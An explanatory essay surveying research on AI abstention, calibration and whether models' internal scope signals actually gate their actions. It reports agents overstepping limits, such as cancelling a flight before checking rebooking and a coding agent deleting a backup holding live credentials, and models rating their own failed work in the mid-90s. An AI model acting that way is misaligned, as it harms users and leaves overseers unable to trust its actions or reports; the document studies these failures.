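# When an AI System's Own Signals Say It Is Out of Scope and It Acts Anyway

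## The limits of competence and permission, and the signals that mark them

An AI system is out of scope when a task is beyond what it can do reliably or what the people in charge of it have allowed. Often there is a sign of this before anything goes wrong, such as a contradiction in the request or a low probability on the chosen answer. These signs may not affect what the system does next. Researchers study whether they do under several names, chiefly abstention, calibration and metacognition.

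*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a user who asks a travel assistant to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The assistant cancels the flight, then finds no suitable seat and reports that the rebooking failed, leaving the user without an outbound flight. It could have avoided this with almost no effort by searching before it cancelled. The sign was even plainer in the benchmark's own runs, where the rebooking instructions contradicted each other from the start. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

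### Models, agents and ways of abstaining

The assistant in that case is a language model with some ordinary software around it. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The model computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers each layer produces are the model's activations. Activations vary with the input, so they can carry information about a case that never appears in the output.

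*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does next. The software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, makes this possible. When the model writes a tool call (the name of a function, such as a flight search, with the details filled in), the harness runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Some tools only look things up or check a condition. Others change something in the outside world, such as cancelling a booking, which stays cancelled whatever the model writes afterwards. A system commits when it takes the requested action or gives a substantive answer, and abstains when it withholds the action or answer.

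Researchers have not agreed on what counts as abstaining. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum, from a flat "I don't know" to an answer that expresses doubt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts a caveat or a partial answer. For agents, *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a pause that blocks the next tool call without ending the task, while the agent asks for the missing detail, runs one limited check, or hands over to a person. Liu, Zhang and colleagues are stricter and require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so an agent fails if it stops midway without saying anything or if it acts and then hedges.

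The second half of that rule seems right for agents. Readers can weigh a caveat that appears next to a doubtful answer before they rely on it, but a caveat that follows a cancelled booking comes too late to prevent the cancellation. The first half is more debatable, since an agent that stops without saying so at least leaves the booking intact.

### Two limits

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested models on obscure factual questions with four options each, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" A model that never learned the winner's name can only guess. It has reached a limit of competence because it is allowed to answer but can't do so reliably.

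An agent can exceed its permission on a task well within its competence. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked coding agents to tidy a directory of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old backup holding the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five.

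Qu and colleagues define *A* as the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. They call an action "overeager" if it falls outside *A* and either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. Users rarely spell *A* out, so the agent has to infer it. Some permission failures therefore begin as failures of competence, because the agent infers *A* wrongly.

A developer can also set the permission limit by purpose. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages) to turn general models into narrow assistants, such as a medical appointment scheduler, and then asked them exam questions from unrelated fields. The model should refuse these questions, even though it may well be able to answer them correctly. Lei, Gumma and colleagues consider an agent that answers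 a forbidden but harmless query to have lost control. That is a strong description of a scheduler correctly answering a maths question, but the answer does show that the system prompt failed to restrict the model to its purpose.

One request can exceed both an agent's competence and its permission. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian imagine a payroll agent whose user writes "give Sarah a bonus". The payroll tool needs an employee number, an amount and a reason, and the agent has none of them, so it would have to guess to make the call. Suppose also that the company lets the agent draft payments but not submit them. If the user supplies the surname, the amount and the reason, the agent no longer has to guess, but it still lacks permission to submit the payment.

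Wen and colleagues express the decision to abstain as a single function. For a request *x* and a draft response *y*, let *a*(*x*) be how answerable the request is, *c*(*x*, *y*) the model's confidence in the response, and *h* how well the request and response accord with human values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any of these is 0, answers fully if all are 1, and otherwise follows a rule the designer picks. The terms *a* and *c* cover competence, but *h* covers only part of permission. A request to tidy a directory doesn't conflict with human values and would pass a filter for harmful requests, even if the system had no permission to change that directory.

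### Questions without a good answer

An AI system may be unable to answer a request for different reasons, and the sensible response depends on the reason. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The system needs the dog's weight, which the owner can supply. If someone asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize in physics, the system should correct the false premise, because he won only one. A request may also include all the necessary facts and still be ambiguous. Liu, Zhang and colleagues include instructions to "finalize" something, which could mean saving it or sending it.

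The award question is a different kind of case. The request is clear and the answer is on record, but the model lacks the knowledge, which a search tool can supply. The same is true of events after a model's training ended.

Finally, nobody can know some outcomes in advance. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked agents whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. Such questions are aleatoric, meaning that chance decides them, and no tool call can settle them today. The other kinds are epistemic and become answerable once someone supplies what is missing. The boundary is not always sharp. Aggarwal concedes that ten-day rain forecasts have modest skill, so a model that reports a 24% chance of rain may be behaving correctly.

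*AbstentionBench* also includes questions of taste and questions on which no consensus exists. These are poor tests of the competence limit because it is hard to say what a correct answer would be. Problems deliberately made unanswerable are better tests. Kirichenko and colleagues delete everything before the final sentence of a math word problem and keep the intact original as a control. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses a collection of competition problems whose makers altered them in five ways: deleting key information, making it ambiguous, setting unrealistic conditions, adding unrelated objects, or removing the question. Because the experimenters introduced the flaws themselves, there is little argument about whether the model should have answered.

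*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that in all these failures, a model without enough information answers a different question from the one the user asked. This fits the dog case well, because any definite dose assumes a weight, but it fits the Bitcoin case poorly, because a forecast of next month's price answers exactly the question the client asked.

### Five places to look for a signal

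A scope signal is anything in the system's context, outputs or internal state that carries information about whether a case is out of scope. Who can read the signal depends on which of these three it appears in.

| Place | What it can hold | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool results | A stated boundary, a contradiction, a search that finds no seat | Anyone with the full transcript; users often see only part of it |
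| Output probabilities | How the model spreads its probability over the possible answers | The developer, and outsiders if the provider's interface returns the figures |
| Stated confidence | The model's estimate of its own answer, in words or as a number | Anyone who can put a question to the model |
| Activations | Internal patterns that differ between cases within and beyond the limit | The developer; with an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, anyone with the hardware |
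| Written reasoning | Doubts or objections on the way to an answer | The developer, and users if the product displays it |

Kumaran and colleagues studied three of these together. They obtained GPT-4o's output probabilities through OpenAI's public interface, measuring the probability of each of the four options just after the word "Answer:". To measure stated confidence, they showed each model its own answer in a separate pass and asked it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". To record and alter activations, they used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, which they could run themselves. Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property in them.

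Information about permission can reach a model in fewer ways than information about competence. The operator decides what is allowed, so that information has to come through instructions, tool results, or training. The model's probabilities and activations can reflect a limit on permission only after it has arrived by one of those routes.

### Calibration, ranking and the two errors

One way to judge a model's confidence is by its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model is well calibrated if it correctly answers four of five questions on which it reports 80% confidence, and two of five on which it reports 40%.

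AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Here the six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2, and equal in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

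A second model gets the same questions right and wrong, but reports 99% where the first reported 80%, and 90% where the first reported 40%. Its AUROC is still 0.71 because the order is unchanged, but its calibration is poor, with an average gap of about 35 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A third model reports 60% every time and gets six of its ten answers right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which questions to answer, and its AUROC is 0.5. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) notes that psychologists make the same distinction in people. They call the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones sensitivity, and measure it separately from calibration.

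Suppose each model answers only when its confidence is above 50%. The first model answers five questions and gets one wrong, which is a false commitment. It abstains on the other five, but would have got two of them right, and those two are false abstentions. The second model answers all ten and makes four false commitments. With a threshold of 95%, its decisions would match the first model's exactly. A better threshold can make up for poor calibration of this sort, but no threshold can help the third model, because its confidence is the same on every question.

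Suppose a model would answer six of ten questions correctly and four incorrectly. If it abstains on all ten, it makes no false commitments but six false abstentions, so judging a model requires both error rates. Aggarwal combines them by taking the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines and subtracting the share of answerable questions that it declines. A model that always declines scores zero, as does one that never declines. If the four questions the model would get wrong are treated as unanswerable, and it declines three of those and two of the other six, its score is 3/4 − 2/6, or about 0.42.

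These calculations don't determine whether an agent has permission to act. An agent can be 99% confident that it is able to delete a file, and be right 99% of the time, without being permitted to delete it.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had a framework for such cases long before language models. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of how the task is going. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending information that can start, continue or end an action. Control brings back no information of its own, so a system needs monitoring as well. Having one does not guarantee the other, and Nelson and Narens sketch a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it.

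From outside, it can be hard to tell whether someone misjudged their own competence or judged it correctly and acted anyway. In an experiment by Nelson and a colleague, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they recalled only 49% on the later test. They may have misjudged what they had learned, or judged it well enough and stopped anyway. Asking them would only partly resolve this, since Nelson and Narens regard people as imperfect measuring devices of their own internal processes and treat introspective reports as data to explain. The same caution applies to a model's stated confidence and written reasoning.

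Several recent works apply Nelson and Narens's framework to language models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) separates systems that monitor without controlling, systems that control without monitoring (they apply the same policy to right and wrong answers), and systems that couple the two. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) couples them through an external harness, which asks the model to assess itself before and after each attempt at a problem and uses those assessments to decide whether to stop, try again or combine attempts. The paper presents this as an operational translation of the framework, not a literal model of human memory.

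The cancelled flight could be a failure of either kind. If the agent never searched for a seat, it had no information about seats to act on. If its instructions contradicted each other, the information was available before the cancellation, and the model either failed to register the contradiction or registered it and cancelled anyway. Only in the last case is the missing part a gate, a causal link from the signal to the action. The booking record looks the same whether or not the model registered the contradiction.

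## What it means for a signal to gate an action

A scope signal gates an action if a different signal, with everything else the same, would have led to a different action. The change must also go in the right direction, so that a strong signal makes the system stop, ask or hand over, and a weak one lets it carry on. With a working gate, the travel assistant would cancel the flight when the rebooking instructions made sense and ask a question when they contradicted each other.

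This is a causal claim, so watching the assistant at work can't establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the interventionist account, on which X causes Y if a "surgical" change to X, one that can affect Y only through X, would change Y. A barometer shows why the surgery matters. Its reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so anyone who sees a low reading should expect bad weather, but pushing the needle down by hand won't bring on a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" in front of a value that someone has set, to separate it from a value that someone has merely observed. In that notation, a gate requires that

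*P*(abstain | do(signal = strong)) > *P*(abstain | do(signal = weak))

with the rest of the situation fixed. The comparison uses probabilities because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs.

Whether a signal gates an action can depend on the rest of the situation. For example, a coding agent might ask before deleting files during a conversation but not when it runs unattended overnight.

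A gate can also act on a mistaken signal. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper on what it takes for a system to represent something, holds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a model wrongly registers an easy question as unanswerable and declines it, the gate has still worked, because the error was in the signal.

### Decoding, correlation and caveats

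Researchers can often decode a signal that has no effect on what the model does. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that a successful probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but leaves open whether the model uses that property. The information may be "leftover" from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's three criteria for representation, which treat use as a separate requirement: the activations must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong.

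Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features that align with a truth probe differ from those that affect a model's answer. They told Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, to answer true-or-false statements incorrectly, and took an existing probe that detects truth from its activations. They then split the activations into thousands of simpler features and ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%.

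A signal can influence an action without controlling it in the way a gate requires. Even the features that affected the model's answers were not detecting false statements. In one test of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model became no more accurate.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and swapped activations between runs to see which ones affected the prediction. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but swapping those activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. A probe's failure to find a signal is therefore only weak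 evidence that none exists.

A signal that correlates with stopping is closer to being a gate, but correlation isn't enough. Suppose a model has learned to decline questions that contain unfamiliar names. Unfamiliar names also tend to lower its confidence, so low confidence and declining would occur together even if confidence had no effect on declining. To rule this out, researchers have to change the confidence itself, as Kumaran and colleagues did by steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs).

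Such changes are rarely as clean as the definition requires. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways they go wrong. An intervention may leave some of the targeted information behind, so a researcher can miss a real gate. Or it may damage other properties that are correlated with the target, so the researcher can find a gate that isn't there.

A caveat followed by the action is the easiest case to misread, because the doubt is visible even though it didn't stop the action. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) cites reports of leading models that acknowledged an ethical violation in their own reasoning and went ahead with it.

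### When the chance of success justifies acting

A gate also needs a threshold at which it closes. The standard treatment began with machines that read printed characters. Worn type and noise make some characters hard to identify, and Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing.

The rule follows from comparing averages. Let *p* be the probability that acting succeeds, *b* the gain from success, *c* the loss from failure and *a* the cost of abstaining. Acting is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and abstaining is worth −*a*. Acting is better when

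*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −*a*, which rearranges to *p* > (*c* − *a*)/(*b* + *c*).

If a successful action gains 1, a failed one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0, the threshold for acting is a 4/5, or 0.8, probability of success. At exactly 0.8, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.8, so acting is no better than abstaining. If abstaining instead loses 0.5, perhaps because a customer has to wait for a person, the threshold falls to 3.5/5, or 0.7. The system should then act when its probability of success is between 0.7 and 0.8, where previously it should have abstained.

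*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rule in terms of costs alone. The largest chance of error worth accepting is the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of being wrong minus the cost of being right. If a gain counts as a negative cost, this ratio equals (*a* + *b*)/(*b* + *c*), which is 0.2 in the first example.

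The system doesn't need an exact value of *p*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses Chow's 1970 version of the rule and points out that, with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A gate can therefore work well with a rough signal, as long as the signal falls on the right side of the threshold.

Setting a confidence threshold that correctly separates acting from abstaining is harder for unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the model can't recover the right answer from the input, from novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data. Many ordinary classifiers produce a confidence score that reflects ambiguity but not novelty. They can therefore be confident about an input they weren't trained to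 handle, and a rule based on that score will then let the system act.

The costs may also be unknown. If a hospital's specialists can review at most 50 scans a day, that limit sets the threshold for referral, and nobody has to assign a cost to each one. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this version, which also goes back to Chow's 1957 paper.

Hendrickx and colleagues also classify systems by where rejection happens. A separate filter can screen each input before it reaches the predictor, or a second component can check the predictor's confidence afterwards. In both designs, an engineer can point to the gate in the code. The third design trains one model to produce either an answer or a rejection. The two functions affect each other during training and can't be told apart inside the model. A language model that can write either an answer or "I don't know"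 has this third design, so researchers need experiments to find out whether it has a gate at all.

### Prohibitions and doubtful permission

Chow's rule cannot represent a ban. Suppose the payroll agent, which may draft payments but not submit them, has every detail right and the submission is certain to go through. Then *p* = 1, and under the formula it should submit however large *c* is, because *c* counts only when the action fails. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the ban, but a large enough benefit would outweigh any finite penalty, whereas the company's ban applies regardless of the benefit.

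The system has to rule out any action its rules forbid before it applies the threshold to the remaining options, such as drafting the payment or asking someone to submit it. If the company wants an exception for emergencies, it can write one into the rules.

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer offers a partial parallel. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a model that answers as many cases as possible while keeping the expected loss on answered cases below a target. The target is a real constraint, because answering more cases never justifies exceeding it. The parallel is only partial because the target limits an average. A classifier with an error target of 1% can meet it and still get one case in a hundred wrong, but an agent that wipes one forbidden database can't make up for it by leaving 99 others alone.

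Often the agent can't tell whether it has permission, as with the old backup in the directory that Qu and colleagues asked agents to tidy. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user wants the backup deleted. Deleting it scores 1 if the user wants that and −20 if not, and leaving it scores 0 either way. Deleting then averages 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, so leaving the backup is better. If the agent could find out first, it would delete the backup only when the user wanted that, and would average 0.9.

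The difference between 0.9 and zero is the expected value of perfect information, which *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the average gain from knowing the true state before choosing. If the loss from interrupting the user is less than 0.9, the agent should ask. By the same calculation, it needn't ask about everything. If there is a 99% chance that the user wants a trash file gone, and the loss from wrongly deleting it is only 0.1, knowing for certain would add 0.001.

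The calculation understates the case for asking, because a reply from the user can authorise the deletion. More searching can't, even if it might raise the agent's estimate that the user wouldn't mind. An answer about permission can change what the agent is allowed to do, whereas an answer about competence only gives it information.

### The argument that a system knew and acted anyway

People often describe these failures by saying that the system knew better. That description rests on four premises:

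1. The system's state carried the information that the case was out of scope.
2. The information was available where and when the system made the decision.
3. Stopping was possible and was the better option.
4. The signal did not govern the action.

High probe accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model's internal state carried the information that a task was out of scope, because the probe may have learned something else that tends to accompany such tasks. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues made maths problems unanswerable by deleting all but the last sentence, which also made them shorter. A probe could separate these from the originals by length alone, and its accuracy would then show nothing about whether the model had registered that a number was missing. A researcher can check for this by testing the probe on short complete problems and long incomplete ones. Without such a test,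 high accuracy is weak evidence.

**The signal was available for the decision.** Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains, which someone examining its internal states could in principle recover, from the information it uses and the information available to its self-assessment. Many experiments show only that a model can give the right judgement when asked. *Principled Under Pressure* has a model judge an action as an outside observer and then puts it in a matched scenario as the agent. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asks in one prompt whether a source of reports is lying and in another which of two new options will pay. If the source is lying, the model should pick the option that the source reported as losing. Models that had correctly spotted the lie did not reliably do this. When the prompt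 stated the answer, they chose correctly at least 98.7% of the time, so they could read the question well enough.

The first prompt may create the judgement it is supposed to detect. Okcu and colleagues had a model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a maze drawn in text, and in three examples it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway. Those reports also came from separate queries, so they show that the model could work out where the wall was, but not that it had done so when it moved.

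A doubt that appears near the end of a model's written reasoning may come after the model has settled on an action. Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move at once. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. Among 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. A late doubt could still have mattered. The researchers identified the settling point by looking back over the whole trace, and a preference that didn't change might have changed if the text had contained a stronger objection.

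**Stopping must have been possible and better.** Some response formats leave no way to decline. In the first part of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, models could not abstain, so they had to pick an answer even when their confidence was very low. Only the later part, which added an option to abstain, could show a failure to stop. The maze has the same limitation as the first part. The model had to move left, right, up or down on every turn, so walking into a wall was a bad move and not a failure to abstain.

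The user may also have wanted a best guess. In a pub quiz, there is usually no penalty for a wrong answer or a blank. With *a* and *c* both zero, the threshold is zero and a player should answer everything. Aggarwal's Bitcoin prompt comes close to asking for a guess, since one of its options was to give the client "your best directional probabilistic call now". When models saw a full panel of market figures in the original stock-market version, they took that option 54.0% of the time. The figure falls to 7.5% if only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count as commitments. Most of these models gave close to even odds, which is a fair answer to a client who asked for a best call. But the prompt also explicitly offered the option to decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The objection would be much weaker if the prompt stated the penalties for a wrong answer and for a refusal.

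One bad action can't establish that **the signal did not govern the action**. The signal may have made stopping more likely without reaching the threshold. Researchers have to vary the signal and see whether the action changes. If it doesn't, they may have missed the part of the signal the model uses, or the information may affect the action by a route they didn't block. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, anyone who removed only the features the probe relied on most would have seen few answers change and might have concluded that truth played little part. Okcu and colleagues found that editing activations gave them limited control over the next move, but that the model's choice followed reasoning text transplanted from another decision.

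They also estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move, given the position that a probe decoded. On their scale, the average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the position became harder to decode. This suggests that control can improve while the available information gets worse. The evidence is indirect because they inferred the values from the model's own moves, and part of the fall may only reflect moves that became easier to predict.

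Agolli raises the deeper objection that perhaps the signal shouldn't have governed the action. Suppose an agent correctly finds a security flaw in some software. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify a mistake. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion. Agolli argues that keeping the conclusion can be a sign of competence if the process that keeps or drops conclusions responds to evidence unavailable to the self-assessment.

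When an agent's self-assessment disagrees with the process that decides which conclusions to keep, a good overall record doesn't settle which to trust. Suppose that, out of 100 conclusions, the self-assessment is right about 90, the process is right about 95, and both are wrong about the same one. They then disagree about 13 conclusions, and the self-assessment is right about only 4 of those. If the agent would have kept all 13, always following the self-assessment would throw out 9 sound conclusions to catch 4 bad ones.

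This argument is strong for belief but weaker for action. Agolli accepts that a negative self-assessment can justify checking, qualifying a report or delaying action even when the agent has good grounds to keep its belief. The agent in the example can keep believing the flaw exists and still have someone confirm it before shutting down a server. The argument also has little bearing on a clear prohibition, since being right about the outcome doesn't give the agent permission to act.

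### Two imaginary models

In the questions Aggarwal wrote about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, the word "will" appears in every unanswerable item and in none of the answerable ones. Aggarwal calculates that a model that declined every question containing "will" and answered all others would get a perfect score for telling them apart.

The definition gives a clear result once the signal is specified. The model declines to answer "Will Bitcoin be higher in 30 days?" but answers "Is Bitcoin going to be higher in 30 days?", so the word "will" gates its action. Whether anyone can know the answer does not. The model declines to say who witnessed Shakespeare's will. It also declines one of Aggarwal's control questions, whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, which a clock would settle. Yet it answers whether a die that someone has rolled and covered shows a six.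 Within Aggarwal's original questions, the word does carry information about scope, and the gate looks perfect there because "will" appears in exactly the questions that can't be answered.

A model might voice doubt before every action and always proceed. If deleting the doubt from its reasoning or making it stronger doesn't change what the model does, the doubt does not gate its actions. Because the doubt comes before safe and unsafe actions alike, it also carries no information about any of them, so the argument that the model knew and acted anyway fails at its first premise.

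Suppose instead that the model expresses doubt only when a task is out of scope, but always proceeds anyway. Its doubts are now informative, so software that blocked the next tool call after each expression of doubt would stop the agent at the right moments. The combined system would then have a working gate, though the model alone still would not.

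## What confidence scores and internal probes reveal

A gate can only be as good as the signal it responds to. A model's confidence scores usually separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, but the scores can be far too high or too low. Probes can also find information in the model's activations that its confidence scores barely reflect.

### Training a model to predict its own success

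Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied whether Anthropic's models of the time could predict which questions they would get right. A model estimated the probability that "I know", called P(IK), from the question alone, before writing an answer. To train a model to do this on trivia, they had it answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the model learned to predict a probability of about two-thirds.

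On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Performance on other tasks was uneven, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, and only 0.606 on story completion, where the model gave low probabilities to everything. Training on those tasks as well raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.853.

The predictions also responded to new information. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. A good signal of competence should rise in this case, because the article contains the missing fact.

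P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models of the same size trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions that only A got right and 40.8% on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on the questions that only B got right and 40.9% on those that only A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each model itself knew, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

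*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. When one model answered yes and another no, the first was hardly more likely to do better, once the researchers accounted for differences in overall skill. Mathematics looked like an exception only because the reasoning models worked out the problems while answering whether they could solve them.

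A gate doesn't need this kind of self-knowledge, since a model could sensibly stop at a question that is hard for every model. The more serious problem is that confidence mainly tracked performance on items that were trivial or impossible for all the models. Moran and Whiting found that confidence and performance were largely unrelated on the items in between, where a warning would be most useful.

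### Calibration in newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that reports 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower is better.

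Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did worst with 0.367. Five of the models did worse than the benchmark's baseline of 0.1875, the average for a model that guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so a better baseline is a model that always reports its own average accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69.4% right. If it had reported 69.4% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.212, almost the same as its actual score of 0.213. Poor calibration cancelled any benefit from differences in its confidence between right and wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% right, which gives a baseline of 0.182, and by that comparison its confidence was much more useful.

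Some of the questions were about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The stronger models usually reported 25% confidence on these, which is appropriate for a pure guess, but they were right considerably more often than that. This is underconfidence, though it also suggests that the answer options contained clues. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the same questions to a volunteer, who had internet access and one minute for each. The volunteer scored 0.105, close to the best models, but one person's score is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

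In tests of newer models, calibration varied greatly between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at spotting AI-generated faces, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). But when GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own coding work in *AgentTime* (2026), it gave marks in the mid-90s to several runs that had earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work on the same tasks, typically by more than 10 points.

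*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that, among specialised models that return a decision with a probability, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. The two GPT-6 models in the comparison were overconfident by 16 and 18 points.

The largest gap between confidence and success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chance of resolving each one was 61.7%, and it resolved nine (10.3%).

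Part of that gap may come from how the conjectures were chosen. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problems it rates most promising will include many of the overestimates. The model could therefore look overconfident on these problems even if its estimates were right on average across all open problems. This effect is unlikely to explain all 51 points, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap it explains.

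The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. There were only nine successes, and they weren't independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. If the ranking holds up, it can help a mathematician decide what to try first, but the stated probabilities still wouldn't be safe to act on. Under a rule of acting only above 80%, as in the earlier example of a serious error, the model would have attempted nine conjectures and resolved three.

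### Finding a direction for unanswerability

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, such as answerable and unanswerable questions, and records the activations at one layer and one position in the text. Most researchers then use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts these weights to fit the labels and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in training.

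Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method. They gave two small open-weight models a passage and a question, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. In one example, the passage stated that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question asked what came after Early Gothic. The researchers averaged each model's activations separately for unanswerable and answerable questions, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space.

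Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones. The difference is (2, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new question with activations (2.6, 5) then scores 2.6 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2.6, so the second number has no effect. If the threshold is 2, the method classifies the question as unanswerable.

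Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and each combination of layer and position gives a different direction. Lavi and colleagues kept the direction that most increased the probability of "unanswerable" when they added it to the activations. They scored it by F1, which falls when a method misses unanswerable questions or flags answerable ones. Across four datasets, its F1 averaged 83.7% for Llama 3 8B and 82.4% for Gemma 3 12B. A logistic regression probe did slightly better, with 86.5% and 87.8%.

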